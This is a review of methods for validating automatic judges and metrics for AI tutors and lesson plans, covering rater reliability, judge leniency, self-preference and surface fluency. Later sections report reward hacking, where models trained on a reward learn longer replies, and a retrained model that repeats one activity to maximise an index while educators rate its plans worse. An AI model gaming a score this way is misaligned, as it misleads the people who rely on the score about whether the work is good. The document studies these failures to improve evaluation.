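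If every model does something well, a criterion that gives them all full marks is correct, and tightening it would create score differences that don't matter to teachers.

Experts wrote the tasks for four scenarios themselves. One is an interdisciplinary lesson plan, scored on 15 dimensions, including the coherence of the theme, the design of the activities and whether a teacher could carry it out. Another is an exam question with a real-world context, scored on five dimensions: the problem, its solution, the context, its usefulness for teaching, and its values. None of the five depends on how students answer the question.

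Eleven experts scored the output of four models from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. Their reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.87 to 0.89. Alpha describes the average of the whole panel, and it rises with the number of raters *k*:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here *r* is the typical correlation between two raters. With 11 raters and an alpha of 0.88, *r* is only 0.4. The average of 11 ratings is stable, but if a school has one teacher review a plan, a second teacher would probably rate it rather differently.

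The table shows the scores for question writing. Each row is a scorer, and each column is the model that wrote the questions.

| Scorer | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | InnoSpark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3.96 | 4.07 | 2.82 | 3.98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.52 | 4.83 | 3.59 | 4.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.52 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.98 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.94 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.60 | 4.86 | 3.63 | 4.66 |

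All four judges agreed with the experts about which models wrote the best and worst questions, so their scores could help in choosing between models. But their scores were much higher than the experts'. GPT-4.1 gave GPT-4o's questions 4.72, close to full marks, while the experts gave them 2.82.

For lesson plans, the comparison is doubtful. Three of the experts' four average scores, and their variances, match those for a different task, guided tutoring, to three decimal places, probably because of a copying error. The judges agreed with one another that Gemini and InnoSpark wrote the best plans and GPT-4o the worst, but the published human scores are not a reliable check on that ranking.

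### Reading texts for a given grade

Teachers often ask a chatbot for a passage that suits a particular grade. The traditional check is a readability formula such as Flesch-Kincaid:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A model can satisfy this formula without making the text easier to understand. Cutting the average sentence from 16 words to 8 lowers the grade level by about three, even if the ideas stay the same. The formula also ignores meaning. In "the jury retired", the verb is short and familiar, but a child who knows only the sense "stopped working" will misread the sentence.

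Learning Commons, which publishes open tools for developers of educational software, describes eight programs meant to fill this gap in the *Introduction* to its text evaluators. One judges a text's overall grade level. The other seven each score one aspect of an informational text: vocabulary, sentence structure, organisation, clarity of purpose, directness of meaning, the background knowledge it assumes, and its references to other works or ideas. They use an existing rubric from Student Achievement Partners, an American literacy organisation. The grade-level program also returns another grade band that could manage the text with support, and names the support, such as teaching some words beforehand (Learning Commons' *Grade Level Appropriateness* describes its output in full).

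The published accuracy of Learning Commons' text-rating programs is modest. The vocabulary program rates a text on four levels, from slightly to exceedingly complex. Learning Commons' *About this evaluator* reports that at least one expert agreed with the program's rating for 52% of texts in grades 3 and 4. That was a third better than a simple prompt, which implies about 39% for the latter. Learning Commons reports that the sentence-structure program agreed with experts on 53% of texts for grade 3 and 54% for grade 4. It has since revised the vocabulary prompts, so the current version's accuracy may differ.

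The programs were tested on texts from a collection of published excerpts released in 2021, according to Learning Commons' *Student-facing Text*. Teachers with at least two years' experience in the relevant grade rated the texts, after passing a test against about 80 examples per grade that literacy experts had already scored. A further limit is that the texts predate today's chatbots, so the programs may be more or less accurate on what chatbots write. Learning Commons' *Core concepts* recommends running a program three times and taking the majority result, and warns against using it alone for important decisions.

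Generated texts miss their target grade level often enough to matter. MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to teachers, cites an analysis in which 66% of generated texts were at the right grade level. The figure was 87% in social studies and 35% in science, where school standards require technical words. Most of the texts that missed were one grade band too high. MagicSchool also reports 70% to 100% for its other tools, but this is a company's account of its own products.

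Learning Commons also offers programs for feedback, alignment with school standards, and skills such as critical thinking in students' work, but it lists none for whole lesson plans. It acknowledges that its feedback programs have been validated only for grades 6 to 12 and for one kind of exercise, in which a student completes a claim with "because".

### What a reader of the page cannot score

A lesson plan can describe good teaching but allow too little time for it. For example, a plan may give ten minutes to an activity in which 28 ten-year-olds fold and cut paper strips to compare 1/2 with 1/3, when handing out the scissors could take half of that time. ELMES+ includes feasibility among its 15 dimensions, but the experts judge it by reading. A quick first check is to have teachers of that age group estimate the minutes for each activity without seeing the plan's own figures, though teaching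 the lesson once is a better test.

**Fit with other lessons.** Much of a lesson's quality depends on what came before it. When Li and colleagues traced unit scores to single lessons, they found no evidence in the lesson for 41.8% of lesson-criterion pairs. EQuIP is meant for whole units, so a judge that sees only one lesson plan can't score the criteria that depend on other lessons. A model also can't build on an earlier lesson unless the benchmark item describes it. In EduAgentBench, GLM-5.1 failed to revise some slides, and only a check of the course files revealed this.

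**Factual slips.** Small errors can be hard to spot in a long document. If a model's answers are right 98% of the time, about a third of its 20-question worksheets will contain at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). A teacher who prints the answer key on the way to class may learn of the error from a student. Such a slip has little effect on an average score. With 15 equally weighted dimensions, dropping from 5 to 1 on accuracy lowers the average by only 0.27 points. In the guided tutoring scenario of ELMES+, Gemini misread the problem and the experts marked it down for relevance, but it still averaged 3.94 out of 5. Benchmark builders can keep high scores on other dimensions from masking factual errors by making accuracy a condition for passing.

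Reviewers also need to find errors quickly, and the models in SciEval were poor at citing evidence. At best, 38% of the sentences they cited resembled those the coders had chosen. In one example, two versions of Qwen gave a lesson the right score but cited the wrong pages. A teacher who wanted to verify the score would have to search the document, and the average lesson is more than 16 pages long.

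**Editing.** A plan is useful to a teacher only if adapting it takes less time than writing one. In an article promoting a partner's product, Learning Commons (2026) argues that teachers have no time to edit generated texts, but it gives no measurements. A benchmark builder could give several teachers the same plan to adapt for their own classes, record how many minutes each spent, and keep both the original and edited versions. For comparison, a second group would be timed writing a plan on the same topic from scratch. The edits could also help improve the rubric, because if most teachers cut the same activity, the rubric should probably have penalised it. Finding out whether students then learn more would take a randomised trial.

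## Checking an automatic judge against teachers

Many benchmarks for tutoring, feedback and lesson plans depend on a judge, because teachers cannot mark thousands of replies every time a new model comes out. Before relying on a judge, a benchmark builder can compare its marks with teachers' marks on a sample, much as an exam board checks a new examiner. The check has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of replies that covers every task, every tested model and the whole range of quality.
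2. Have several teachers mark the sample without knowing which model wrote a reply or what mark the judge gave it.
3. Measure how closely the teachers agree with one another on each criterion.
4. Measure how closely the judge agrees with the teachers on each criterion.
5. Compare average marks to find out whether the judge is too generous or too strict, and whether it favours some models.

### Drawing the sample and marking it blind

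The sample needs bad replies as well as good ones, and the studies of science lessons mostly lacked bad ones. *ANVIL* (2026), which tested a system that writes analogies for lecturers, added deliberately poor analogies because experts had rated most of the system's output highly. On a four-point scale, the judge and the experts agreed moderately on two criteria (alphas of 0.66 and 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the ratings were reduced to adequate or inadequate, the alphas rose to 1.00 and 0.81. A judge like this can filter out poor material, but it is less useful for ranking good material. Deliberately bad examples are also easier to spot than the faults of a strong model.

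Teachers can share out the replies and mark only some of them in common. For *iRULER* (2026), a tool that helps people revise their writing, two English tutors marked 96 essays. Both marked 24 of the essays, which showed how far they agreed, and they split the other 72. This took 120 ratings instead of 192, but three quarters of the essays had only one tutor's mark to compare with the judge's.

Teachers should see only what the judge sees. In *ExplainRoute* (2026), a test of programming tutors that do not give answers, three teaching assistants marked 200 replies using the same rubric and information as the judge. That information included a label for the version of the tutor, which a stricter check would hide. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study outside education, the raters knew neither the source model nor the judge's marks. The raters who checked the uptake scores of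 Neagu and colleagues saw the judge's scores first.

### How closely teachers agree

Teachers agree more on some criteria than on others. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had six experienced tutors rate each of 40 replies to primary-school students' mistakes, in two sets of 20. The reliability of the six tutors' average rating was 0.82 for usefulness in both sets, but only 0.64 and 0.58 for whether the reply sounded human.

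A single tutor's rating has a reliability of only about 0.43 for usefulness and 0.2 for sounding human, by the formula used for the ELMES+ panel. An automatic judge that disagrees with one teacher may therefore be no worse than another teacher.

The opposite mistake is to measure the judge's agreement with the teachers' consensus, then compare it with the teachers' agreement with one another. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, the judge reached a kappa of 0.746 against the raters' majority vote, while the raters reached only 0.362 with one another. The paper warns against comparing the two figures because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual raters' errors. It is fairer to compare each teacher with the majority of the others, then compare the judge with the same majorities. TutorBench reports a similar check.

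### One annotator and Kendall's W

EduBench shows how hard it is to interpret an automatic judge's marks without a second human annotator. Xu and colleagues paid one annotator $2.22 per reply to mark 990 replies, from five models answering 198 test questions. Four automatic judges marked the same replies: DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and QwQ-Plus.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of raters with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when the raters put the replies in the same order. W between the human and the model was 0.63 for DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and QwQ-Plus, and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues describe values around 0.6 as strong consistency.

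That description is too generous for two raters. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the distances of reply *i* from the middle rank in the two raters' rankings. W is the sum of the squared combined distances, divided by the value it would have if the rankings were identical:

W = Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ)² / Σ(2xᵢ)²

If there are no ties, both raters use the same set of ranks, so Σxᵢ² and Σyᵢ² are equal. Call this sum Q. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is Σxᵢyᵢ / Q, so

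W = (2Q + 2ρQ) / 4Q = (1 + ρ) / 2

Two unrelated rankings therefore have a W of 0.5, not 0. A W of 0.63 means a correlation of 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26, and a W of 0.56 means 0.12. With ten raters, the same W of 0.63 would mean an average correlation of 0.59 between pairs of raters. Xu and colleagues do not report these correlations, which are calculated here from their published W values.

The conversion is exact only when there are no ties, and marks on a 1-to-10 scale that are mostly 8s and 9s produce many. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they treated ties. If they did not correct for them, ties would have lowered W, and the real correlations could be higher. For example, if ties had reduced Q by a tenth for both raters, a W of 0.63 would mean a correlation of 0.40.

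Agreement also varied by criterion. The table gives the values for the human and DeepSeek V3, the model whose marks Xu and colleagues used for their main results.

| Criterion | W | Correlation, assuming no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Sound reasoning | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Clarity | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Basic facts | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Subject knowledge | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Motivation and guidance | 0.54 | 0.08 |

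On the last three criteria, DeepSeek V3 agreed with the human less than any other judge did. Nearly all the replies got high marks for facts, which left little difference to rank, but this does not explain the low agreement on motivation and guidance. DeepSeek R1 agreed with the human much more on that criterion, with a W of 0.67, so a builder might use different judges for different criteria.

The judges also gave all their marks for a reply at once, which can blur the differences between criteria. Sunkavalli found that when a judge marks several aspects of an essay together, a general impression of the essay influences every mark (the *halo effect*). Marking each aspect in a separate call halved this effect.

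These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Xu and colleagues published EduBench in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The published abstract describes the same scenarios and the same use of human annotation but gives no figures for the judge check, so anyone who cites the numbers should confirm them in the published tables.

### Leniency that depends on the task

Kendall's W and rank correlations cannot detect leniency in a judge, so builders also need to compare average marks. In EduBench, DeepSeek V3's marks for the five tested models averaged 8.8 across the nine scenarios, while the human's averaged 7.9.

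| Scenario | DeepSeek V3 | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 9.31 | 7.36 | +2.0 |
| Teaching material | 9.29 | 8.02 | +1.3 |
| Personalised content | 9.14 | 7.92 | +1.2 |
| Personalised learning support | 9.07 | 8.04 | +1.0 |
| Emotional support | 9.00 | 8.04 | +1.0 |
| Error correction | 9.09 | 8.19 | +0.9 |
| Question generation | 9.03 | 8.13 | +0.9 |
| Idea provision | 8.51 | 8.08 | +0.4 |
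| Automatic grading | 6.95 | 7.70 | −0.7 |

On average, the judge gave the models their highest marks for problem solving, while the human gave them their lowest marks for it. Subtracting the average difference from every mark would not fix this, and it would make the judge's marks for grading even more severe. The judge's average was lower than the human's on only one of the twelve criteria, finding and correcting errors (7.2 against 8.1).

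Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the judges' generous scores. The judges may misread the scoring criteria, and training on human preferences may make them less likely to give negative feedback. Neither explains the low marks for grading.

How other judges' scores compare with experts' also varies by task. In ELMES+, GPT-4.1 was far more generous than Liu and colleagues' experts on question writing but stricter on guided tutoring, where it gave an average of 2.5 out of 5 and the experts gave 3.5. Showing the judge some replies that experts had marked brought its scores closer to theirs, but experts have to prepare those examples.

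An average can also hide where a difference comes from. In *ExplainRoute*, the teaching assistants' marks were on average 0.27 points higher than the judge's. Most of that gap came from one of the five versions of the tutor, which got 3.92 from the assistants and 2.82 from the judge. The judge therefore rated that version much lower relative to the others than the assistants did.

### Signs of favouritism

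On EduBench's problem-solving questions, the human evaluator ranked Qwen Max's answers first, those of the 14B version of Qwen2.5 second and DeepSeek V3's third. As judges, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 each ranked their own answers first, and R1 ranked V3's second. GPT-4o, which had no answers in the test, gave the same top two as the human, in the same order.

This looks like favouritism, but rankings alone cannot establish it. A better test is to subtract the human's mark from the judge's for each model. On problem solving, DeepSeek V3 marked itself 2.2 points higher than the human did, Qwen Max 1.5 points higher, and the 7B Qwen, the weakest model, 2.4 points higher. Across all nine scenarios, its marks exceeded the human's by 1.04 points for itself, 1.01 for the 14B Qwen and 1.15 for the 7B. Much of the pattern may therefore arise because the judge gives weak and strong answers marks that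 are too similar. Each scenario also has only 22 questions, and on problem solving the human's marks for the first- and third-placed models differed by only 0.27 points.

Xu and colleagues tested for self-preference separately by having Qwen Max, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 choose between pairs of their own and one another's replies. DeepSeek V3 chose its own replies 86 times, while Qwen Max chose DeepSeek V3's replies 101 times and DeepSeek R1 chose them 110 times. This is good evidence against self-preference in paired choices, but the benchmark has the judge mark one reply at a time, because GPT-4o chose the first reply in a pair about 82% of the time.

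They also report that QwQ, a reasoning model, chose DeepSeek R1's replies over DeepSeek V3's 90% of the time, while GPT-4o chose each about equally often. They interpret this as a bias towards other reasoning models. But the human annotator also gave R1 higher marks than V3 in eight of the nine scenarios, so QwQ may have been the more accurate judge. The test has no human choice for each pair, so it cannot separate bias from good judgement.

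### How ELBench chose its judge

Jiang and colleagues did a fuller check before choosing a judge for ELBench. They drew 300 replies, 100 for each of three kinds of open-ended task, balanced across models and the range of scores. Three experts marked every reply blind, and then five candidate judges from different developers marked the replies with the same rubric. Qwen3.6 agreed most closely with the experts on all three kinds of task, with an average weighted kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for the other candidates.

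The samples partly explain the contrast with EduBench's low correlations. Jiang and colleagues included replies across the range of scores, and it is easier to agree on the order of very good and very bad replies than on the order of mostly good replies from five models. The published kappa is also slightly too high because it was calculated on the same replies used to choose the best of five candidates.

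The experts agreed with one another at 0.86, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks the experts about as closely as they track one another. But they compared the judge with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than any one expert. If kappa behaves like a correlation *r*, a fourth equally good expert would agree with the average of the other three at about

r / √((1 + 2r) / 3) = 0.86 / √(2.72 / 3) ≈ 0.90

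By that standard, the judge is somewhat worse than an expert, though still good.

In the benchmark itself, Qwen3.6 marks each reply nine times and the most common mark counts. Voting reduces random variation but strengthens any consistent tendency. If a judge gives a reply the same mark on 70% of its calls, that mark will win a majority of nine about 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

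The check for whether the judge favours certain models is weaker. Jiang and colleagues report agreement for each kind of task, but not for each tested model. With about 33 replies per model, they could have detected only large differences in how leniently the judge marked each one. If the gap between the judge's mark and the experts' typically varied by a point from reply to reply, a difference in leniency of less than half a point between two models could easily be chance.

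They argue that a Qwen judge cannot favour its own family because none of the nine tested models belongs to it. But the two InnoSpark models probably do. The model page *InnoSpark HPC RM 32B*, from Shanghai Innovation Institute and East China Normal University, describes the first InnoSpark series as a Qwen model with further training. A later version, sii-research's *InnoSpark3.0-9B-260630*, also started from Qwen. The tested 235B version may have too, since Qwen3 comes in that size. The InnoSpark models finished last overall, but favouritism could still have raised their Basic Education scores.

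A second judge from another model family is a useful check for favouritism, but it cannot replace the experts. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutoring with images, two judges' scores correlated at over 0.98, while the judge's correlation with human experts was 0.725. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models, which found that the stronger ones make similar mistakes even when they come from different companies, so two judges can agree because they share an error.

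### When experts disagree, or agree on the wrong mark

Teachers sometimes disagree for good reasons. Suppose a student repeats that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 after two hints. One teacher gives full marks to a reply that offers a third hint, because it leaves the work to the student. Another marks the reply down because the student is stuck and needs to see an example. If a third teacher sides with the first, a majority vote counts the second teacher's mark as an error, and an automatic judge whose scores don't depend on whether a student is stuck will look accurate.

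A builder can ask teachers to write down their reasons whenever their marks differ widely. If the teachers read a criterion differently, the builder should rewrite it. If they imagined different students, the item needs more detail, such as how many hints the student has already had. If they hold different views of good teaching, the builder can keep both marks and report how well the judge agrees with each group. The builder can also report agreement separately for replies the teachers marked unanimously and replies that split them, because on split replies a poor judge can match the teachers about as well as they match one another. *L2-Bench* similarly reports results at four levels of consensus, from 50% to 100%.

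ELBench's annotators have advanced degrees in computer science or education technology, and experience in language processing, AI safety or educational assessment. They practised on shared examples before marking, and their high agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently. However, experienced classroom teachers might have written different guidelines.

Experts can also be too forgiving. In ELMES+'s guided tutoring task, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a high average score although it had misread the problem. The table shows how four judges and the experts scored the tutors.

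| Scorer | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | InnoSpark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 2.76 | 3.94 | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.10 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 3.96 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.86 | 1.58 | 4.01 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 1.57 | 2.91 | 3.52 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.79 | 2.66 | 3.30 | 4.13 |

Liu and colleagues call Gemini's mark for its own tutoring severe self-preference. It is 2.1 points above the average of the other three judges, while Gemini's marks for the other tutors are at most 0.6 above theirs. Gemini may have favoured its own work, or it may have misread the problem again when marking. Either way, its mark for itself is almost the same as the experts', so if judges were checked only for agreement with experts, Gemini would seem the best judge of its own tutoring and the judges that penalised the misreading would seem too strict. Benchmark builders can avoid this by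 specifying in the rubric, before marking starts, how many points a tutor loses for misreading the problem.

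## Checking whether scores reward teaching or polished wording

A judge and a panel of teachers may agree about a tutor's reply because they all like how it reads. A reply can be long, smooth and encouraging, with phrases such as "let's explore this together", and still not address the student's mistake. These qualities of wording are its *surface fluency*. The teaching decision is what the tutor chooses to do for this student at this point, such as giving a hint, showing a worked example or moving on. A score is misleading if it rises with surface fluency while the teaching decision stays the same or gets worse.

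A rubric may reasonably give a point for tone, because tone matters to a ten-year-old. But a friendly opening shouldn't also earn points for addressing the student's mistake. Benchmark builders can't detect this problem from average scores, because stronger models often write better prose and make better teaching decisions, so builders have to deliberately separate the effects of wording and teaching on the score.

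### Pairs that differ in one respect

The most direct test is to write several versions of a reply, changing only the wording or only the teaching decision. For the child who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a good decision might be to ask a question that exposes the mistake, and a poor one might be to set another sum. Suppose a judge scores four versions from 1 to 10 on how well they address the mistake.

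| Decision | Plain wording | Mark | Polished wording | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" | 5 | "What a thoughtful start! Fractions can be tricky. Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" | 8 |
| Poor | "Now try 1/4 + 1/5." | 3 | "What a thoughtful start! Practice builds confidence. Now try 1/4 + 1/5." | 7 |

Polished wording raises the mark by 3 points when the decision is good and 4 when it is poor, an average of 3.5. The better decision raises it by 2 points in plain wording and 1 in polished wording, an average of 1.5. Polish should have almost no effect on a criterion about the mistake, but this judge would rank the polished reply that ignores the mistake above the plain one that addresses it.

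Results from one set of four could reflect a quirk of the item, so a benchmark builder needs dozens of sets. A teacher should also check that polishing the wording did not change the teaching decision. For example, adding "look at your denominators" would give the student a hint.

Benchmark builders can also keep the task fixed and change what the prompt says about the student. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) took 75 real scenarios from tutoring software that keeps a record of what each student knows. The researchers removed parts of the prompt, such as the student's errors, and measured how much the replies of three models from 2024 changed. If a reply stays the same when the error is removed, it wasn't responding to the error, even if it sounds warm. Llama3-70B's replies changed significantly with the student's errors, but even the best model came only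 marginally close to the software's adaptivity. The test also needs a separate measure of quality, as this study had, because a reply can change without getting better.

### Expert and novice replies

One way to check is to compare existing replies by experts and novices to the same mistake. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) uses data from the BEA 2025 competition, with 2,444 replies by experts, novices and seven models. It converts the annotators' labels on the four dimensions into a quality score from 0 to 8, then identifies which features are associated with higher quality among replies to the same student turn. In the table, 0 means no association after controlling for the other features.

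| Feature of the reply | Association with labelled quality |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +0.65 |
| Presses the student to check accuracy | +0.59 |
| Restates what the student said | +0.35 |
| Presses the student to explain | +0.21 |
| Easy to read | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Length | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Politeness | −0.16 |
| Language of action and control | −0.69 |

The models wrote longer and more polite replies than the experts but pressed students less for accuracy and reasoning. The annotators did not reward the extra length or politeness, which is somewhat reassuring about human labels of this kind. They may still have responded to wording, since varied vocabulary had the strongest positive association with their ratings, though that could also be a by-product of fuller explanations. The programs that measured these features were rough. When Abdulsalam and Aroyehun checked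 the program for detecting pressing for accuracy against human labels, it scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even though they used only the replies it had rated highest and lowest.

The same data show a weakness in tests that compare experts with novices. The novices wrote much shorter replies, so a program that always chose the longer reply would usually choose the expert's. This may account for part of the 84% success rate of the reward model in *MathTutorBench*, which had to choose between expert and novice replies. Comparing experts with models is a harder test, because the model's reply is usually longer. For both kinds of test, benchmark builders should report how often always choosing the longer reply would have been right, much as Rangel and Davalos did for essay marks.

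### Length-adjusted scores and L2-Bench

Length is the easiest part of surface fluency to measure. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained on a reward model's scores learn to write longer replies because these reliably score higher, whether or not they are more helpful or accurate. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of adjusting scores for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Such failures matter in teaching because some students need a full explanation.

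*L2-Bench* shows how much an adjustment can change an education ranking. Researchers at Oxford University Press and the University of Oxford, among others, wrote its 1,000 language-teaching tasks, which include planning lessons, giving feedback and acting as a conversation partner. Nine models answered each task three times. The judge marks each criterion as pass or fail, and the criteria have weights from −10 to +10. The table gives the ordinary score and three variants, in per cent.

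| Model | All tasks | Adjusted for length | 267 hard tasks | 504 confirmed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 73.4 | 87.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 71.6 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 83.7 | 69.9 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 81.7 | 68.5 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 81.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 66.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 65.4 | 80.5 |
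| Qwen3 32B | 65.8 | 66.3 | 53.3 | 66.0 |
| Magistral Small | 50.7 | 53.3 | 40.1 | 49.5 |

The adjustment for length moves GPT 5.4 from second to fourth and leaves the order of the other eight models unchanged. It also cuts Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2.1 points to 0.3, less than the margin of error of about 0.7 on the unadjusted scores. The researchers conclude that GPT 5.4's place depended partly on longer replies, which may take users more time to read. The adjusted score can't show whether the extra text was padding or was needed, for example because a teacher had asked for a full lesson plan. Checking which criteria the extra text satisfied would show which it was.

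The hard tasks are those on which the top three models all scored below 80%. Choosing tasks this way puts those three at a disadvantage, but the order of all the models stayed the same. It also stayed the same on the 504 tasks whose rubrics practitioners had reviewed and confirmed. These checks are evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on easy or badly written tasks. They provide little evidence about whether polished wording raises scores, because the same judge marked the same replies. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also comes from the same family as the top model, although DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with its verdicts on 92.3% of a sample of criteria.

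### Criteria tied to the student

A rubric is harder to satisfy with good prose alone if some of its criteria depend on the particular student. *L2-Bench* has three layers of criteria. One applies to every task of a given type. For example, every course plan should mention the students' aims, such as an exam. Another applies to a single task. The last covers general matters such as age, language level and cultural fit, with weights that depend on the learners. Age suitability has a weight of 10 for primary pupils and 2 for adults.

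Models nearly always passed the criteria about surface features such as formatting and staying on topic, but they differed on those that required using the context. Easy criteria can therefore raise the total score enough to hide weak teaching. If every model passes criteria worth 60% of the points, a model that earns only half of the remaining points still scores 80%. Benchmark builders can avoid this by reporting a separate score for the context criteria.

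Asking teachers which of two replies they prefer is less useful, because the votes alone don't show the reason for the result. In 1,402 blind comparisons for *L2-Bench*, practitioners preferred the reference answer to one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 51.3% of the time, far below the researchers' target of 70%. They clearly preferred the reference answers only on tasks about students' emotions and relationships (64%). Perhaps the model's answers were as good. The reference answers may also have been weaker than intended, since they met only 80.9% of their own criteria when practitioners graded them. Or the practitioners may have chosen by general impression, which polished wording can improve.

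### An index that rose while the teaching got worse

A benchmark builder could avoid rewarding polished wording by scoring only the tutor's decisions. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, built such a metric, the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index, and found in October 2026 that it failed in another way.

A model reads an 80- to 120-word description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five choices, from four options each: how complex the content is, what mental work the learner does, how much support the learner gets, how the learner takes part, and which subject-specific approach to use. Support, for instance, ranges from direct guidance to independent work. Fixed tables based on learning theories score each choice from −1 to +1 by how well it suits the learner, and the index is the average of all 25 scores. The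 model also describes each choice in words, but these descriptions don't affect the index.

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged +0.29 over 2,000 invented learners. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz then tried to correct its 30 weakest plans, which averaged +0.05. They couldn't retrain Gemini because Google doesn't release its weights, so they trained Qwen3-32B on 589 cases, using the highest-scoring choice at every point as the right answer. Before training, Qwen scored about the same as Gemini on the 30 cases and varied its activities about as much.

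Thirty-one educators, all with education degrees, rated the original and retrained plans for those 30 learners on a scale of 1 to 5, in two rounds several weeks apart. They did not know what had changed. As a control, they also rated eight of Gemini's highest-scoring plans in both rounds.

| Plans | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weakest | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
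| 8 controls, unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The retrained model had learned to choose the same options for all five activities, and it did so in every case, including for 200 learners it had never seen. Two people who coded the educators' comments found complaints about repetition in 19% to 25% of the comments on the weakest aspect of a retrained plan, and almost none elsewhere. Retrained plans that drew this complaint averaged 2.2, while the others averaged 3.2.

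### Why the index rewards repetition

This happens because of how the score is calculated. Suppose a simpler metric scores each activity only on the support it gives a beginner at adding fractions. A worked example gets +0.8, practice with hints +0.5, work in pairs +0.2 and solving problems alone −0.4.

| Plan | Activity 1 | Activity 2 | Activity 3 | Activity 4 | Activity 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
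| Support withdrawn step by step | Worked example, 0.8 | Hints, 0.5 | Hints, 0.5 | Pairs, 0.2 | Alone, −0.4 | 0.32 |
| Best option repeated | Worked example, 0.8 | Worked example, 0.8 | Worked example, 0.8 | Worked example, 0.8 | Worked example, 0.8 | 0.80 |

If *f*(*a*) is the score of activity *a* for this learner, the metric is

(*f*(*a*₁) + *f*(*a*₂) + *f*(*a*₃) + *f*(*a*₄) + *f*(*a*₅)) / 5

Each activity is scored independently of the others, so a model gets the highest average by picking the highest-scoring option five times. Better scores for the options would change which activity gets repeated, but the model would still have to repeat one activity to get the highest average, unless two options tied for the top score. The metric scores activity 5 as if the student were still a beginner and had learned nothing from the first four. A teacher would withdraw support as the student improved.

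Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried to fix this by rescoring the plans as if the learner progressed from one activity to the next. Repetition was then no longer generally the best plan, and the retrained plans' advantage over the originals fell from 0.37 to 0.07. When they assumed slower or faster progress, the advantage ranged from −0.02 to +0.15. The plans that the educators preferred still didn't score higher on the index, so adding progress to separate scores was not enough.

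The average also obscured a loss on one of the index's five decisions. For the 200 unseen learners, the retrained model always chose repeated practice as the mental work, whatever the learner already knew. Its score on that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four raised the index from 0.30 to 0.42.

### Valid for measuring and valid for training

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can validly measure how models behave now without being safe to train on. People validate a metric on output that models already produce, but training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, which may be something nobody has examined. They recommend publishing the highest-scoring answer a benchmark allows, so that readers can see whether it is absurd. They also suggest testing the tutor on pairs of learners who differ in only one respect and scoring whether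 its decision changes, and reporting measures such as repetition next to the score without counting them in it.

The argument about averaging holds for any metric of this form, but the study does not show that this index was valid. Even before the retraining, the index had no detectable relationship with the educators' ratings (a rank correlation of −0.15), and the educators rated the 30 lowest-scoring plans as highly as the 8 highest-scoring. Those ratings couldn't have confirmed the index either, since 90% of the first-round ratings were a 4 or a 5 and the raters did not agree with one another beyond chance. The repetition problem also arises only when a benchmark scores several decisions for one unchanging learner. If a benchmark scores one reply to each of many students, a model has no sequence to repeat, although it may still find one template that scores well for most of them.

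The size of the fall in ratings is uncertain for another reason. The retrained model copied nearly all its descriptions (748 of 750) from a bank of 100 stock phrases in its training data, so they no longer mentioned the learner's circumstances. Educators may have marked the plans down partly for this, and the design can't separate the two causes. The comments about repetition suggest that the choices mattered too, because the wording of the descriptions varied. Other limits are that:

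- no educator rated Qwen's plans from before the training, so the comparison relies on Qwen and Gemini having similar scores
- the 30 rated cases were also in the training set
- the learners were invented, and their descriptions barely indicated one of the five conditions the index depends on, the stage of learning
- the raters were graduate students, not practising teachers
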